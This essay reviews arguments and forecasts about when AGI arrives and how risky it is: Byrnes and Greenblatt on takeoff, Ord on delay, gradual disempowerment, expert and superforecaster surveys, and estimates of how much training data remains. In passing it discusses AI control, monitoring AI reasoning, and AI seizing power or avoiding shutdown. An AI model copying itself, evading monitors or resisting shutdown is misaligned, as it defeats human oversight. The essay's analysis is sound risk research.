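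Testing would help less than it does with LLMs, because a brain-like AI would keep changing as it learned, so its good behaviour in a test might not last. A weaker AI couldn't easily check the brain-like AI's work either. If the brain-like AI had spent six months working out a strategy for a new company, the weaker AI would have to redo most of the project to judge a single decision.

Byrnes doesn't think LLMs offer a safer route to AGI. If they ever reached it, he would expect developers to have used much more reinforcement learning and some form of continual learning, which would remove what makes LLMs fairly safe.

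All this assumes that nobody makes a conceptual breakthrough in alignment first, and Byrnes thinks one is possible. Human brains have something like a reward function, and in most people it produces compassion and a wish to follow norms. He guesses that the relevant part is equivalent to some dozens or hundreds of lines of code, and he devotes much of his research to finding out what they are. He therefore rates the danger as high because the problem is unsolved, and an extra 20 years could matter a good deal if people used them to work on it.

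In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, Benson-Tilsen reaches a similar conclusion in a few lines. He writes that nobody has good reason to think any current idea would produce an AGI that is aligned or that accepts correction. This claim doesn't depend on what the AGI will be like or how fast takeoff will be, so it is easier to accept than Byrnes's argument. It also supports a weaker conclusion, because he was judging the ideas of 2023. He urges people to do work that might yield results in 20 or 50 years, which makes sense only if better ideas are possible. In an interview with Reed (2026), the researcher behind Resolution, a new safety nonprofit, made the milder claim that the leading companies' plans for controlling superintelligence could work, but that nobody has a strong argument that they will.

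### Greenblatt's reply

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied under *Foom & Doom 1*. He expects somebody to have an inefficient version of the new method, one that needs a huge data centre, before anybody has the efficient version. He expects such a system to automate big parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Developers could also combine the method with LLMs or train it on human text. Its first products would then look like improvements to AI that people already use.

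Greenblatt used AlphaZero to estimate how much more compute an AI needs to go from skilled human play to strongly superhuman play. A skilled human is about 2 standard deviations above the median player and a strongly superhuman player about 7.5, so the gap is 5.5. AlphaZero gained perhaps 2 to 4 standard deviations with each tenfold increase in compute, so crossing the gap would take 1.4 to 2.75 tenfold increases. Greenblatt puts the total at roughly 30 to 300 times more compute.

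This changes little when applied to Byrnes's figure, because 300 times 2 × 10²² is 6 × 10²⁴, still less than a third of the compute used to train GPT-4. Greenblatt's case for a slower takeoff depends more on two other estimates. He expects a gain of only about 1.2 units per tenfold increase in compute once AIs match top humans, and at that rate closing the whole gap would take nearly 40,000 times more compute. He also expects early versions to need roughly a thousand times the compute of a human lifetime to match top experts. If either estimate is right, training would again require large data centres, and developers would need time to improve the algorithm or get more chips.

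Another commenter argued for expecting useful intermediate stages on the grounds that evolution improves brains in small steps, each of which has to help the animal. He concluded that the brain's algorithm is probably a collection of, say, 20 innovations (a number he made up), each useful by itself. Someone else replied that an engineer who takes apart a modern steam engine and copies it piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place.

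Byrnes accepts that the method will work badly before it works well. He counts his 0 to 30 person-years only from when the new AI does something that LLMs can't, and he thinks an incomplete version wouldn't do that. He also doubts that imitation would help. A smart person who hears something she doesn't understand asks what it means, and he expects she would learn less by automatically repeating it. Greenblatt replied that developers only have to find some use for human data, whether or not a brain would use it that way.

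He also pointed out a problem with one of Byrnes's comparisons, which likened LLMs to the Go programs before AlphaGo and the new paradigm to AlphaGo and its successors. If the comparison holds, LLMs will first automate a substantial share of human work. The new method will then overtake the best humans over a year or two using vast computing resources, which is very different from a small group doing so with a few chips.

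Byrnes's argument depends on incomplete versions of the new method being useless next to LLMs, and complete ones being cheap. Greenblatt's depends on incomplete versions being worth using, and expensive enough to keep the work in large data centres. Neither has much evidence, since the method doesn't exist. The progress of LLMs since 2025 supports Byrnes's argument in one respect, because the better LLMs get, the closer a rival has to come to full general intelligence before anybody has a use for it. A later arrival could therefore bring less warning. But if developers can add parts of the new method to LLMs, millions of users would notice even a partial success.

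### What delay could buy

Many people expect extra years to help. The Metaculus forecasts described earlier also put the risk much lower if advanced AI arrives later. Ord gives reasons for this expectation in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*. He says people met weaker versions of cars and guns first and learned from harms they could manage. Steady progress in AI would give similar warnings, but a sudden jump, such as five years of progress in one year, could skip them.

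Gradual progress could also change what governments are willing to do. People currently have to extrapolate to see why advanced AI might be dangerous, but Ord thinks that closer to the threshold they will only have to look at existing systems. Once leaders believe their own families and countries are in danger, self-preservation could lead the United States and China to agree not to build superintelligence. He doesn't think racing to build it first would work. If the United States came close to a technology that could neutralise China's nuclear weapons, China would have a strong incentive to attack before the technology was ready.

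The main obstacle to an agreement is verification, because each side must be able to check that the other is complying. Ord cites a precedent from the Cold War, when the Americans and Soviets reduced their nuclear bombers by sawing planes in half and pulling the halves apart on the runway, where the other side's spy planes could see them. For AI, he suggests physical inspections, chips that report their location, or destroying equal numbers of chips on both sides. He complains that many people who call verification impossible have thought about it for less than a day.

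Ord lists several risks of using a moratorium to delay AI. Unused compute could pile up, and many developers could crowd just below the limit, ready to race when it lifts. But he also sees how a long moratorium could become easier to maintain, if it came to seem normal and put off investors.

Most of these benefits depend on progress being gradual, and AGI could arrive late without gradual progress. If AGI is late because data and chips run short, LLMs will improve slowly and in public, and leaders will have time to react. If it is late because an idea is missing, there may be no visible progress until somebody has the idea. Verification would also be much harder in that case. The superpowers could count bombers because bombers are large and few, whereas Byrnes expects researchers to train the new AI on something like ten high-end chips.

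One of Ord's proposals, a norm against the most dangerous AI research, might still work in that case because it wouldn't depend on counting chips. He says most researchers don't want to clone humans, so human cloning doesn't happen even though nobody watches every laboratory for it. Byrnes doubts that existing campaigns will dissuade the people he worries about, many of whom sincerely believe that their alternatives to LLMs make AI safer. His main complaint is that the campaigns are about LLMs. He thinks outreach about other kinds of AI is worthwhile, though he expects it to delay AGI only slightly.

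### Whether safety work on LLMs would carry over

The value of a delay also depends on how safety researchers use the time. Byrnes estimates that probably more than 95 per cent of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance think LLMs are on a smooth path to superintelligence. If a new paradigm replaces LLMs, much of their work might not apply to it.

In a comment on *Foom & Doom 2*, Greenblatt named some methods that he thinks would transfer straightforwardly: training on human ratings, interpretability (working out what goes on inside a network) and control (limiting the harm that an AI could do even if it were untrustworthy). Byrnes finds this hard to believe. He compares brain-like AI to MuZero, a 2019 game-playing program that learned by reinforcement, and thinks MuZero and LLMs are wildly different as alignment problems.

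His objection is most specific about training on human ratings. An LLM has already learned habits from text, and this training gently strengthens some of them. Companies limit how far it can move the model. If they push harder, the model drifts into harmless nonsense that happens to score well, such as the word "bean" over and over. A brain-like AI would start without such habits, so all of its behaviour would have to come from the reward. Weak pressure would leave it incapable, and pressure strong enough to make it capable would also make it pursue whatever the score happened to reward.

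Control looks more likely to work on the new AI, because it doesn't depend on where an AI's goals come from. Byrnes himself wants people to work out, before the new AI exists, how to test it in a sealed environment. But control takes time and practice, and a takeoff of a few months would allow little of either.

Ord notes that LLMs do much of their reasoning in ordinary language, so researchers can more or less read their thoughts, which he says earlier thinkers would have found miraculous. An AI that didn't learn from human text might have no reason to reason in words. If so, an AGI that arrived late by another route could be harder to monitor than an early one built from LLMs.

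### Losing influence without a takeover

Byrnes and Greenblatt argue about an AI that might seize power. People could also lose control of the future slowly, without a takeover or a sudden jump in what AI can do. Byrnes sets this possibility aside in his essays.

The philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes decisive risk from accumulative risk. The usual view is of a decisive catastrophe, a single overwhelming event, and she cites an earlier definition by Ord as an example. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller harms build up until they cross a critical threshold. In her illustrative scenario, which Jedlička (2026) summarises in *Why do we need social singularity?*, manipulation, security threats, surveillance, economic disruption and the loss of rights slowly weaken society until it collapses.

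In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a version of the danger in which society need not collapse. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people to function. Pay for work has made up around 60 per cent of American output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent. Companies make what people want because people have money, which they get mainly because companies need their work.

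Governments similarly depend on taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse orders. States funded by oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to listen to them less. Harmful ideologies have also been limited, because a movement that destroys its followers eventually has none left. If AI did the work, generated the tax revenue, staffed the security forces and spread the ideas, all these limits would weaken together.

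This can happen even if no AI wants power, because a company that insists on human oversight loses business to one that doesn't, and countries face the same pressure from their rivals. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, relative disempowerment, in which people may be rich and comfortable but have less and less say. In the worse outcome, absolute disempowerment, people struggle to get land, energy or food because AI-run businesses can pay more.

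The obvious remedies can move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI companies and shares out the money, people keep their incomes. But the government no longer needs their taxes, while they depend on its payments, so the state gains power over them. Aligning each AI with its owner's instructions wouldn't solve this, since every system could do what its owner asked while people as a whole lost influence. This part of the danger may therefore remain even if AGI arrives late and alignment researchers succeed.

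Legal and political power is one possible protection. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a proposal about legal liability for AI agents, answers this worry by arguing that people will still be able to vote for representatives and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues also expect elections to continue, but doubt that votes would have as much influence. Politicians might rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is. A state that didn't need its citizens' work would also lose less by ignoring them.

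Jedlička criticises both slow scenarios for including only feedback that makes matters worse. In both, society slides towards disaster and nobody seriously fights back, which he finds implausible given how people have responded to earlier technologies. He expects AI to provoke organised movements for and against it, and countries to adopt it at different speeds, so trends could reverse as well as continue. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and organise, but argue that companies would use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion. This suggests that resistance would get harder over time, but it doesn't show that people would wait until it was too late. Workers have the most leverage while the economy still needs them, and slow automation would give them longer to use it.

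People can depend on AI without being disempowered by it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines surviving humans as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and have no realistic way to regain it. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. The slow catastrophe is therefore harder to reach than a count of automated jobs would suggest.

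The full scenario also requires machines that can compete with people in almost every role, which is close to the usual meaning of AGI. Anyone who expects LLMs to stop well short of AGI should expect most of this danger to come late too. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will probably have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI working alone, so some of the danger could start earlier.

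A deliberate slowdown wouldn't necessarily keep people in work. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) present an interview about "Plan A", a proposal to slow AI development, spread its power widely and keep the process reversible. Even under that plan, only 8 per cent of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s.

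## Surveys and forecasting tournaments on dates and risk

Byrnes and Benson-Tilsen expect disaster from an AI that may be decades away. Surveys can show whether others also expect advanced AI to come late but consider the risk high, and whether people who expect it later tend to think it less dangerous. The answers depend heavily on who is asked and what counts as a disaster.

### The 2022 tournament

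The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were experts on particular dangers or superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly about politics and economics a year or two ahead. They worked in teams, explained their forecasts in writing and could win prizes for good explanations.

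In a summary written with the institute, Hadshar reports that the median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and a 12 per cent chance that by then it would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The superforecasters' medians were 0.38 and 2.13 per cent. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's forecasts in four months of discussion.

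The tournament's experts were a skewed sample of people who know about AI. About 42 per cent of them had been to a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters.

### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a smaller, more intensive project that the institute ran in April and May 2023. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree try to settle in advance what evidence would change their minds. *Risk Analysis* published a version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in December 2025.

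The organisers recruited 11 sceptics (nine superforecasters and two experts), who had put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1 per cent in the earlier tournament. They also recruited 11 "concerned" experts, whom they expected to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10 per cent. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, recommended some of them. Because the organisers picked both groups for their disagreement, the gap between them doesn't show how common either view is.

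Over eight weeks the participants read background material, argued on a private forum and held video calls in pairs, in which each had to summarise the other's position. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for questions that could be answered by 2030 and might change somebody's estimate for 2100. The organisers chose the most promising and asked participants to spend ten minutes forecasting each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of four others.

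At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.10 per cent chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 25 per cent. By the end, the medians were 0.12 per cent and 20 per cent. Little of this small change came from the discussion. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because of how policymakers had begun to respond to AI after GPT-4.

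The question that narrowed the gap most was whether METR (an organisation that tests AI for dangerous abilities) or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated the effect for a typical pair, a sceptic at 0.2 per cent and a concerned participant at 22.9 per cent. Learning the answer would shrink the gap between them from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average.

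Most of that narrowing would come from the answer "no", which would make concerned participants slightly less worried. "Yes" would raise the median sceptic's estimate tenfold, to 1 per cent, but the median sceptic saw only a 1 per cent chance of that answer. Other questions would push the groups further apart. If at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their own risk estimates by 2030, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop from 25 per cent to 6. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered that question wouldn't change their estimates.

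In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, said the hypothesis he was saddest to give up was that near-term expectations explained the dispute. He also saw no evidence that a thousand hours of discussion would have brought agreement.

### Severe harm after 2100

Both groups expected AI to become very capable. The sceptics gave a median 90 per cent chance, and the concerned group 88 per cent, that "powerful AI" would exist by 2100, meaning AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant domains. But when the organisers asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, the concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Three of the 11 sceptics answered "never".

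At one participant's suggestion, the organisers also asked about a wider set of severe harms caused by AI or its misuse. These included extinction, a halving of the human population, and a fall in average life satisfaction to below 4 out of 10. The table gives each group's median for each period.

| When the severe harm happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
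| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the thousand years | 40% | 30% |

Medians of separate answers don't have to add up, and the sceptics' three periods come to nearly 40 per cent. The sceptics put about four-fifths of their probability after 2100, compared with a tenth for the concerned group. They therefore see a substantial chance of severe harm and expect it late, which their 0.12 per cent figure doesn't show.

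The timing explains only part of the difference between their two answers. Even before 2100, the sceptics thought severe harm more than 60 times as likely as existential catastrophe, while for the concerned group the ratio was less than two. The project defined existential catastrophe strictly, as extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below a trillion dollars a year for at least a million years. A future in which AI ruled over billions of people for ever wouldn't qualify. Many sceptics could imagine terrible harm from AI but doubted that it would, or could, kill nearly everyone.

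The sceptics were still much less pessimistic than Benson-Tilsen, since a 30 per cent chance of a bad outcome over a thousand years leaves a tolerable one more likely than not. They also expected powerful AI this century, followed by a much longer period before it dominated, whereas Byrnes expects a long wait for AGI and then at most two years until superintelligence.

They gave several reasons for this. As with self-driving cars, a long tail of important tasks might still require people. Robots would probably lag behind software. AI might run out of useful training data, though two sceptics said they would revise their views if AI could learn from sensory data much as humans do. People might also choose not to use powerful AI widely. The median sceptic gave this a 20 per cent chance, and the median concerned participant gave it 4 per cent.

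If Byrnes is right about takeoff, these obstacles would barely delay AI's dominance, and much of the harm the sceptics expect in later centuries would happen in this one. Their low risk estimate for 2100 depends on a slow takeoff as much as on any view of whether AI is dangerous.

Karger concluded that both groups are concerned about AI but disagree strongly about when the danger will come. He added that although they agree about powerful AI, they might imagine it doing different things. The numerical forecasts for later centuries deserve little weight, because most research on the accuracy of human forecasts covers periods of two years or less. They are better evidence of what the sceptics think could go wrong.

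### People who work on existential risk

People who work on these dangers full time typically give much earlier dates. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leading figures in AI safety and related fields, asked attendees to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100, and the year by which AGI has a 50 per cent chance of arriving. The organisers defined AGI as AI able to do more than 90 per cent of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people.

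Fifty-nine attendees agreed to let the organisers publish their answers. Their median risk estimate was 25 per cent, with answers from 5 to 95, and their median year for AGI was 2033. High risk estimates were common, but the latest year anyone gave for AGI was 2045, 30 years before Benson-Tilsen's 2075.

Attendees who gave later dates had a weak tendency to give lower estimates of risk. The correlation between date and risk was −0.25, where 0 means no straight-line relationship and −1 means that risk falls in perfect step as the date gets later. Squaring the correlation shows that a straight-line relationship with date accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation in risk estimates. The rest must reflect something else, perhaps views about alignment or about how governments will behave.

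With so few people, the −0.25 is uncertain. If the 59 were a random sample, the 95 per cent interval would run from about −0.48 to 0.01, which just includes zero. The dates were also close together, with half of them between 2031 and 2036. Five extra years might change the risk little even if fifty would change it a lot.

In one respect, though, this is a fairer test than the comparison between sceptics and concerned participants. Every attendee's median date was 2045 or earlier, so the 2100 cut-off excluded little of the danger they foresaw. The cut-off therefore explains little of why people with later dates gave slightly lower risks.

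Dates were more closely related to views on funding. The organisers asked whether the field should spend more or less on various dangers, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). Attendees who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards spending more on the danger of misaligned AI taking over, while those with later dates leaned substantially towards spending less. The overall average was −0.14 for this danger and +0.78 for the danger of people using AI to seize power.

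One critic pointed out that the question was ambiguous. Some attendees may have assumed that every budget could grow, and others that money for one problem had to come from another. A vote for "less" might therefore mean only that the voter thought some other danger was more neglected.

The same critic also said the organisers had invited people partly because they shared certain views, recommended essays by prominent people who held those views, and then presented the poll as the opinion of the field's leaders. He guessed that those views represent about 30 per cent of thinking on the subject. An organiser accepted that the invitations favoured certain views but thought the essays had less influence than the critic suggested, since many attendees had probably answered the poll before reading them. Another critic noted that people who think AGI is far away are less likely to make a career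 of AI safety.

That last kind of selection could also distort the correlation. Suppose people enter the field if they think AGI is close or if they think it is extremely dangerous. People in the field who expect AGI late would then mostly have unusually high risk estimates, because others who expect it late would have chosen different careers. This would weaken the observed link between later dates and lower risk, so the correlation among people in general might be stronger than −0.25.

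Late dates are much more common among AI researchers as a whole. In an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues, respondents estimated the year by which machines were as likely as not to be able to do all human tasks or occupations. The middle half of the answers ran from about 2045 to some time after 2120. Full automation is a harder standard than the one used at the summit, and the surveys were more than two years apart. Still, the gap is so wide that a good part of it probably comes from who answered.

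### Whether experts think slower progress is safer

The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy researchers, as well as superforecasters and the public. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in April and May 2026 the median expert saw an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. AGI here means AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much as a person.

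If AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Allowing for the 20 per cent chance that it doesn't, the experts give AGI an even chance of arriving by the late 2050s.

In the next survey, in May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely AI was to directly cause a catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Panel members answered once assuming slow progress that leaves AI no more than a capable assistant in 2030, and once assuming rapid progress that lets it match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by then. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the experts' medians.

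| Progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

So the experts think that slow progress over the next few years would cut the risk for the century to a fifth of what it would be with rapid progress. Part of this could be because a later AGI leaves less of the century for a catastrophe, but a rough calculation suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. If the risk in the rapid case rises evenly between 2030 and 2050, it passes 2 per cent in about 2035. If slow progress only postponed the same danger, it would have to do so by about 65 years to leave a risk of 2 per cent by 2100, and these experts don't expect AGI to take nearly that long.

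They probably also think AI is safer if it arrives slowly. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists alike argued that faster progress leaves less time for policy and society to adapt.

This counts against the idea that the danger stays the same however late AGI comes. But the question contrasted gradual with rapid progress, whereas Byrnes fears a long wait followed by a sudden jump. The panel's answers don't show what its members would think of that combination.

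The expert panel's dates are also later than the summit's, and its risk estimates are lower. The definitions differ, and only the summit's included permanent disempowerment. The panel thought lesser harms were much more likely, giving a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage.

### How accurate the forecasters have been

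People trust the low risk estimates in large part because of the superforecasters' record. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the adversarial collaboration argued that a case for high risk must be weak if it can't persuade people chosen for predicting well. Another thought the concerned side had little choice but to rely on long theoretical arguments, since it was predicting something that had never happened.

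By mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the 172 questions from the 2022 tournament, including four on how well AI would do at difficult tests. Three asked about standard tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (a wide range of academic subjects) and QuALITY (reading long passages). The fourth asked when AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened, as reported in the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025).

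| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The superforecasters' median date for the Olympiad gold was 2035, and the experts' was 2030. The experts gave each result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did, which is a reason to prefer the experts' view of AI progress. The four results are weaker evidence than four independent successes would be, because faster improvement in language models explains all of them.

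The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as energy and weapons. Both were too optimistic about cheap green hydrogen and about capturing carbon dioxide from the air. Individual forecasters did no better than simply assuming no change or extending the existing trend. People who had predicted the first three years well were about as worried about existential risk as those who had predicted them badly.

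Forecasters sometimes predict AI progress accurately or overestimate it. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores forecasts by 421 people, most of whom thought AI would probably match human workers at every task by 2030 or soon after. Their median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40 per cent, and the actual best was 40.7. Their forecasts were too high for a programming test and too low for a cybersecurity test. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined $16 billion in annualised revenue, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The researcher Ajeya Cotra, who came third, reported in Planned Obsolescence that her forecasts were somewhat too high on test scores and much too low on revenue.

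In that survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted AI developments in 2025 about as well as those who expected it later. Accurate benchmark predictions can't show whether AGI needs a new idea, because someone can predict next year's scores correctly and still think the tests measure little of what AGI requires.

One of the expert panel's recent forecasts may also prove too low. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, based on how many hours a skilled person would need. When the institute began its survey in April 2026, the best model had a time horizon of 1.5 hours on software tasks at 80 per cent success. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos. That was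 close to the experts' figure, with more than seven months of the year left. The panel had also raised its expectations of AI's overall impact since the previous summer, and superforecasters had raised theirs more than experts.

The superforecasters' underestimates of AI progress are a good reason to move their long-range dates earlier, but a weaker reason to raise their estimates of risk. After the 2022 tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that AGI would exist by 2070. On that assumption, the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 1 per cent, up from their earlier 0.225 per cent for extinction caused by AI. The experts' median rose from 2 to 6 per cent. So even a superforecaster who had become certain of AGI by 2070 would typically still have given a much lower risk than the experts did. For extinction by 2200, the medians were 3 per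 cent for superforecasters and 7 per cent for experts, so the superforecasters again expected much of the danger to come after 2100.

The rest of the gap is a disagreement about what AGI would do to people, which nobody has a track record of predicting. The organisers tried to get around this by rewarding participants for predicting one another's long-range forecasts. Those who were best at this gave lower risks. The top fifth of the AI experts put the chance of AI killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 3 per cent, compared with 12 per cent for the AI experts as a whole. But that top fifth was only five people, and skill at predicting other people's forecasts may have little to do with being right about AI.

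Karger and colleagues are also wary of the highest estimates. They found that strong believers in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried others were. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they are unlikely to be proved wrong, which would apply to sceptics too.

The lowest estimates are unreliable for a different reason. People find it very hard to estimate small probabilities, and Karger said in the 2024 interview that researchers don't know how to elicit such forecasts. When the institute asked members of the public about existential risk, their median answer was 5 per cent with one wording and 1 in 15 million with another.

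## Estimates of how much training data is left

The sceptics argued in 2023 that a long delay was likely, partly because AI developers might run out of useful training data. Bigger language models need more text to learn from, and developers were more than doubling their training sets every year, while the amount of text on the web was growing by at most 10 per cent a year. If both trends continued, a single training run would eventually need all the usable human-written text on the public internet.

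Epoch AI has twice estimated when good training text will run out. In November 2022 its researchers expected this to happen in about 2024. In June 2024 they moved the date to about 2028.

### Counting the text

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, began by estimating the size of the web. They looked up how many results Google reported for each of 100 words, ranging from common to rare, and compared these counts with how often each word appears in a large sample of web pages. This gave an estimate of about 250 billion pages in Google's index. The average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes, so the index holds roughly 440 trillion tokens. A simulation that allowed for the uncertainty in each figure gave a median of 510 trillion, with a 95 per cent interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

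Much of this text is repetitive or badly written. Based on other groups' filtering experiments, Villalobos and colleagues judged that developers could use 10 to 40 per cent of it without much loss of performance. Developers can also train on the same text several times, though the model learns less with each pass. Villalobos and colleagues assumed that repetition could multiply the effective supply by three to five. After both adjustments, the stock comes to about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 per cent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

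They then projected demand in two ways, first by extending the past trend. Across about 80 language models from 2010 to 2024, training sets grew by a factor of 2.4 a year, and the largest reached about 10 trillion tokens.

The other started from compute. Training takes about six operations for each token and each parameter (one of the model's adjustable numbers), so a model with *N* parameters and *D* tokens needs *C* = 6*ND* operations. Earlier experiments had found that a given amount of compute produces the best model when there are about 20 tokens for each parameter. Putting *N* = *D*/20 into the formula gives

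*D* = √(20*C*/6).

Training with a hundred times more compute requires only ten times more text. Epoch's researchers gave the two projections equal weight and arrived at a median estimate of 2028 for when demand for text will overtake supply, with an 80 per cent interval from 2026 to 2032. The training run at that point would use about 5 × 10²⁸ operations.

The size of the stock has little effect on the date of the shortage because demand grows 2.4-fold each year. Finding twice as much text would postpone the shortage by less than ten months. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that private social media posts and messages could raise the raw total to 3,000 trillion tokens, which would delay the shortage by about a year and a half. They doubted that companies could use much of this text, since it belongs to competing platforms and training on it would violate people's privacy. Paying people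 to write more is hardly practical either. Ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words a year, and their wages would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

### Why the date moved

*Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) gave the earlier estimate. Its method was much the same, but two of its assumptions about usable text were different.

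| | 2022 estimate | 2024 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Source of good text | About half web pages, half books, papers and other curated text | Mostly web pages, carefully filtered |
| Repetition | Not counted | Stretches the supply several times |
| Usable stock | About 10 trillion tokens | About 300 trillion tokens |
| Used up | About 2024 | 2026 to 2032 |

Experiments published in 2023 overturned both assumptions. Well-filtered web text trained models better than curated collections did, which raised the estimated stock by a factor of five. Models could also learn from several passes over the same text, which raised it by another factor of two to five. Together these changes take the estimate from 10 trillion tokens to between 100 and 250 trillion, most of the way to the new figure.

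The estimated supply of usable text grew about thirtyfold in under two years, mainly because researchers had learned to use existing text better. This is a reason to read any predicted exhaustion date as assuming current methods. Another increase of that size isn't guaranteed, since the estimate already includes the gains from filtering and repetition.

Villalobos and colleagues did not predict in either estimate that AI progress would stop when the text ran out. In 2022 they said their own assumption that there would be no major gains in data efficiency was unrealistic. They polled some of Epoch's staff and put the chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040 at about 20 per cent. In 2024 they thought progress beyond 2030 would need new methods, which they expected researchers to find.

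### Overtraining

The 2028 date assumes that developers choose the model size that performs best for the compute they spend on training. Many choose a smaller model because it is cheaper to run, and train it on more text to make up for its size. It performs slightly worse than a larger model trained with the same compute. This practice, known as overtraining, uses up text sooner.

Meta, for example, trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or 214 tokens per parameter, about 11 times the usual ratio of 20. With compute held fixed, raising the ratio fivefold takes about 2.2 times as much text (√5), and raising it a hundredfold takes ten times as much. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that the text would run out in 2027 if developers overtrained their largest models by a factor of five, and in 2025 if the factor were 100. Under some assumptions about customer demand,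 the higher factor would be more profitable.

That 2025 date has passed, and the training sets that developers have disclosed are still far below 300 trillion tokens. Heavy overtraining is common in small models. NVIDIA used more than 20 trillion tokens to train a 30-billion-parameter model documented in August 2026, over 30 times the usual ratio of tokens to parameters. Overtraining is much more expensive for the largest models, which are the ones that would exhaust the supply.

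### How near the limit developers are in 2026

OpenAI and Google didn't publish the sizes of the training sets for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, so the best evidence comes from companies that release their models' weights. The Chinese company Moonshot trained the model in *Kimi K2* (2025) on 15.5 trillion tokens. DeepSeek, another Chinese company, reports more than 32 trillion in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Alibaba had already used 36 trillion for its Qwen 3 models in 2025, so these figures show little growth over the following year. Developers may have been short of good text, or they may have improved their models more by spending on reinforcement learning instead.

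DeepSeek's 32 trillion tokens are nearly a third of about 100 trillion, which is a fifth of the 510 trillion tokens on the indexed web. They are only about a tenth of Epoch's 300 trillion, but that figure includes the benefit of training on the same text more than once. The share of good human text that any one developer has used could be well below a third, because some training data is now synthetic, meaning that AI models generated it. NVIDIA, for example, lists synthetic data among its sources.

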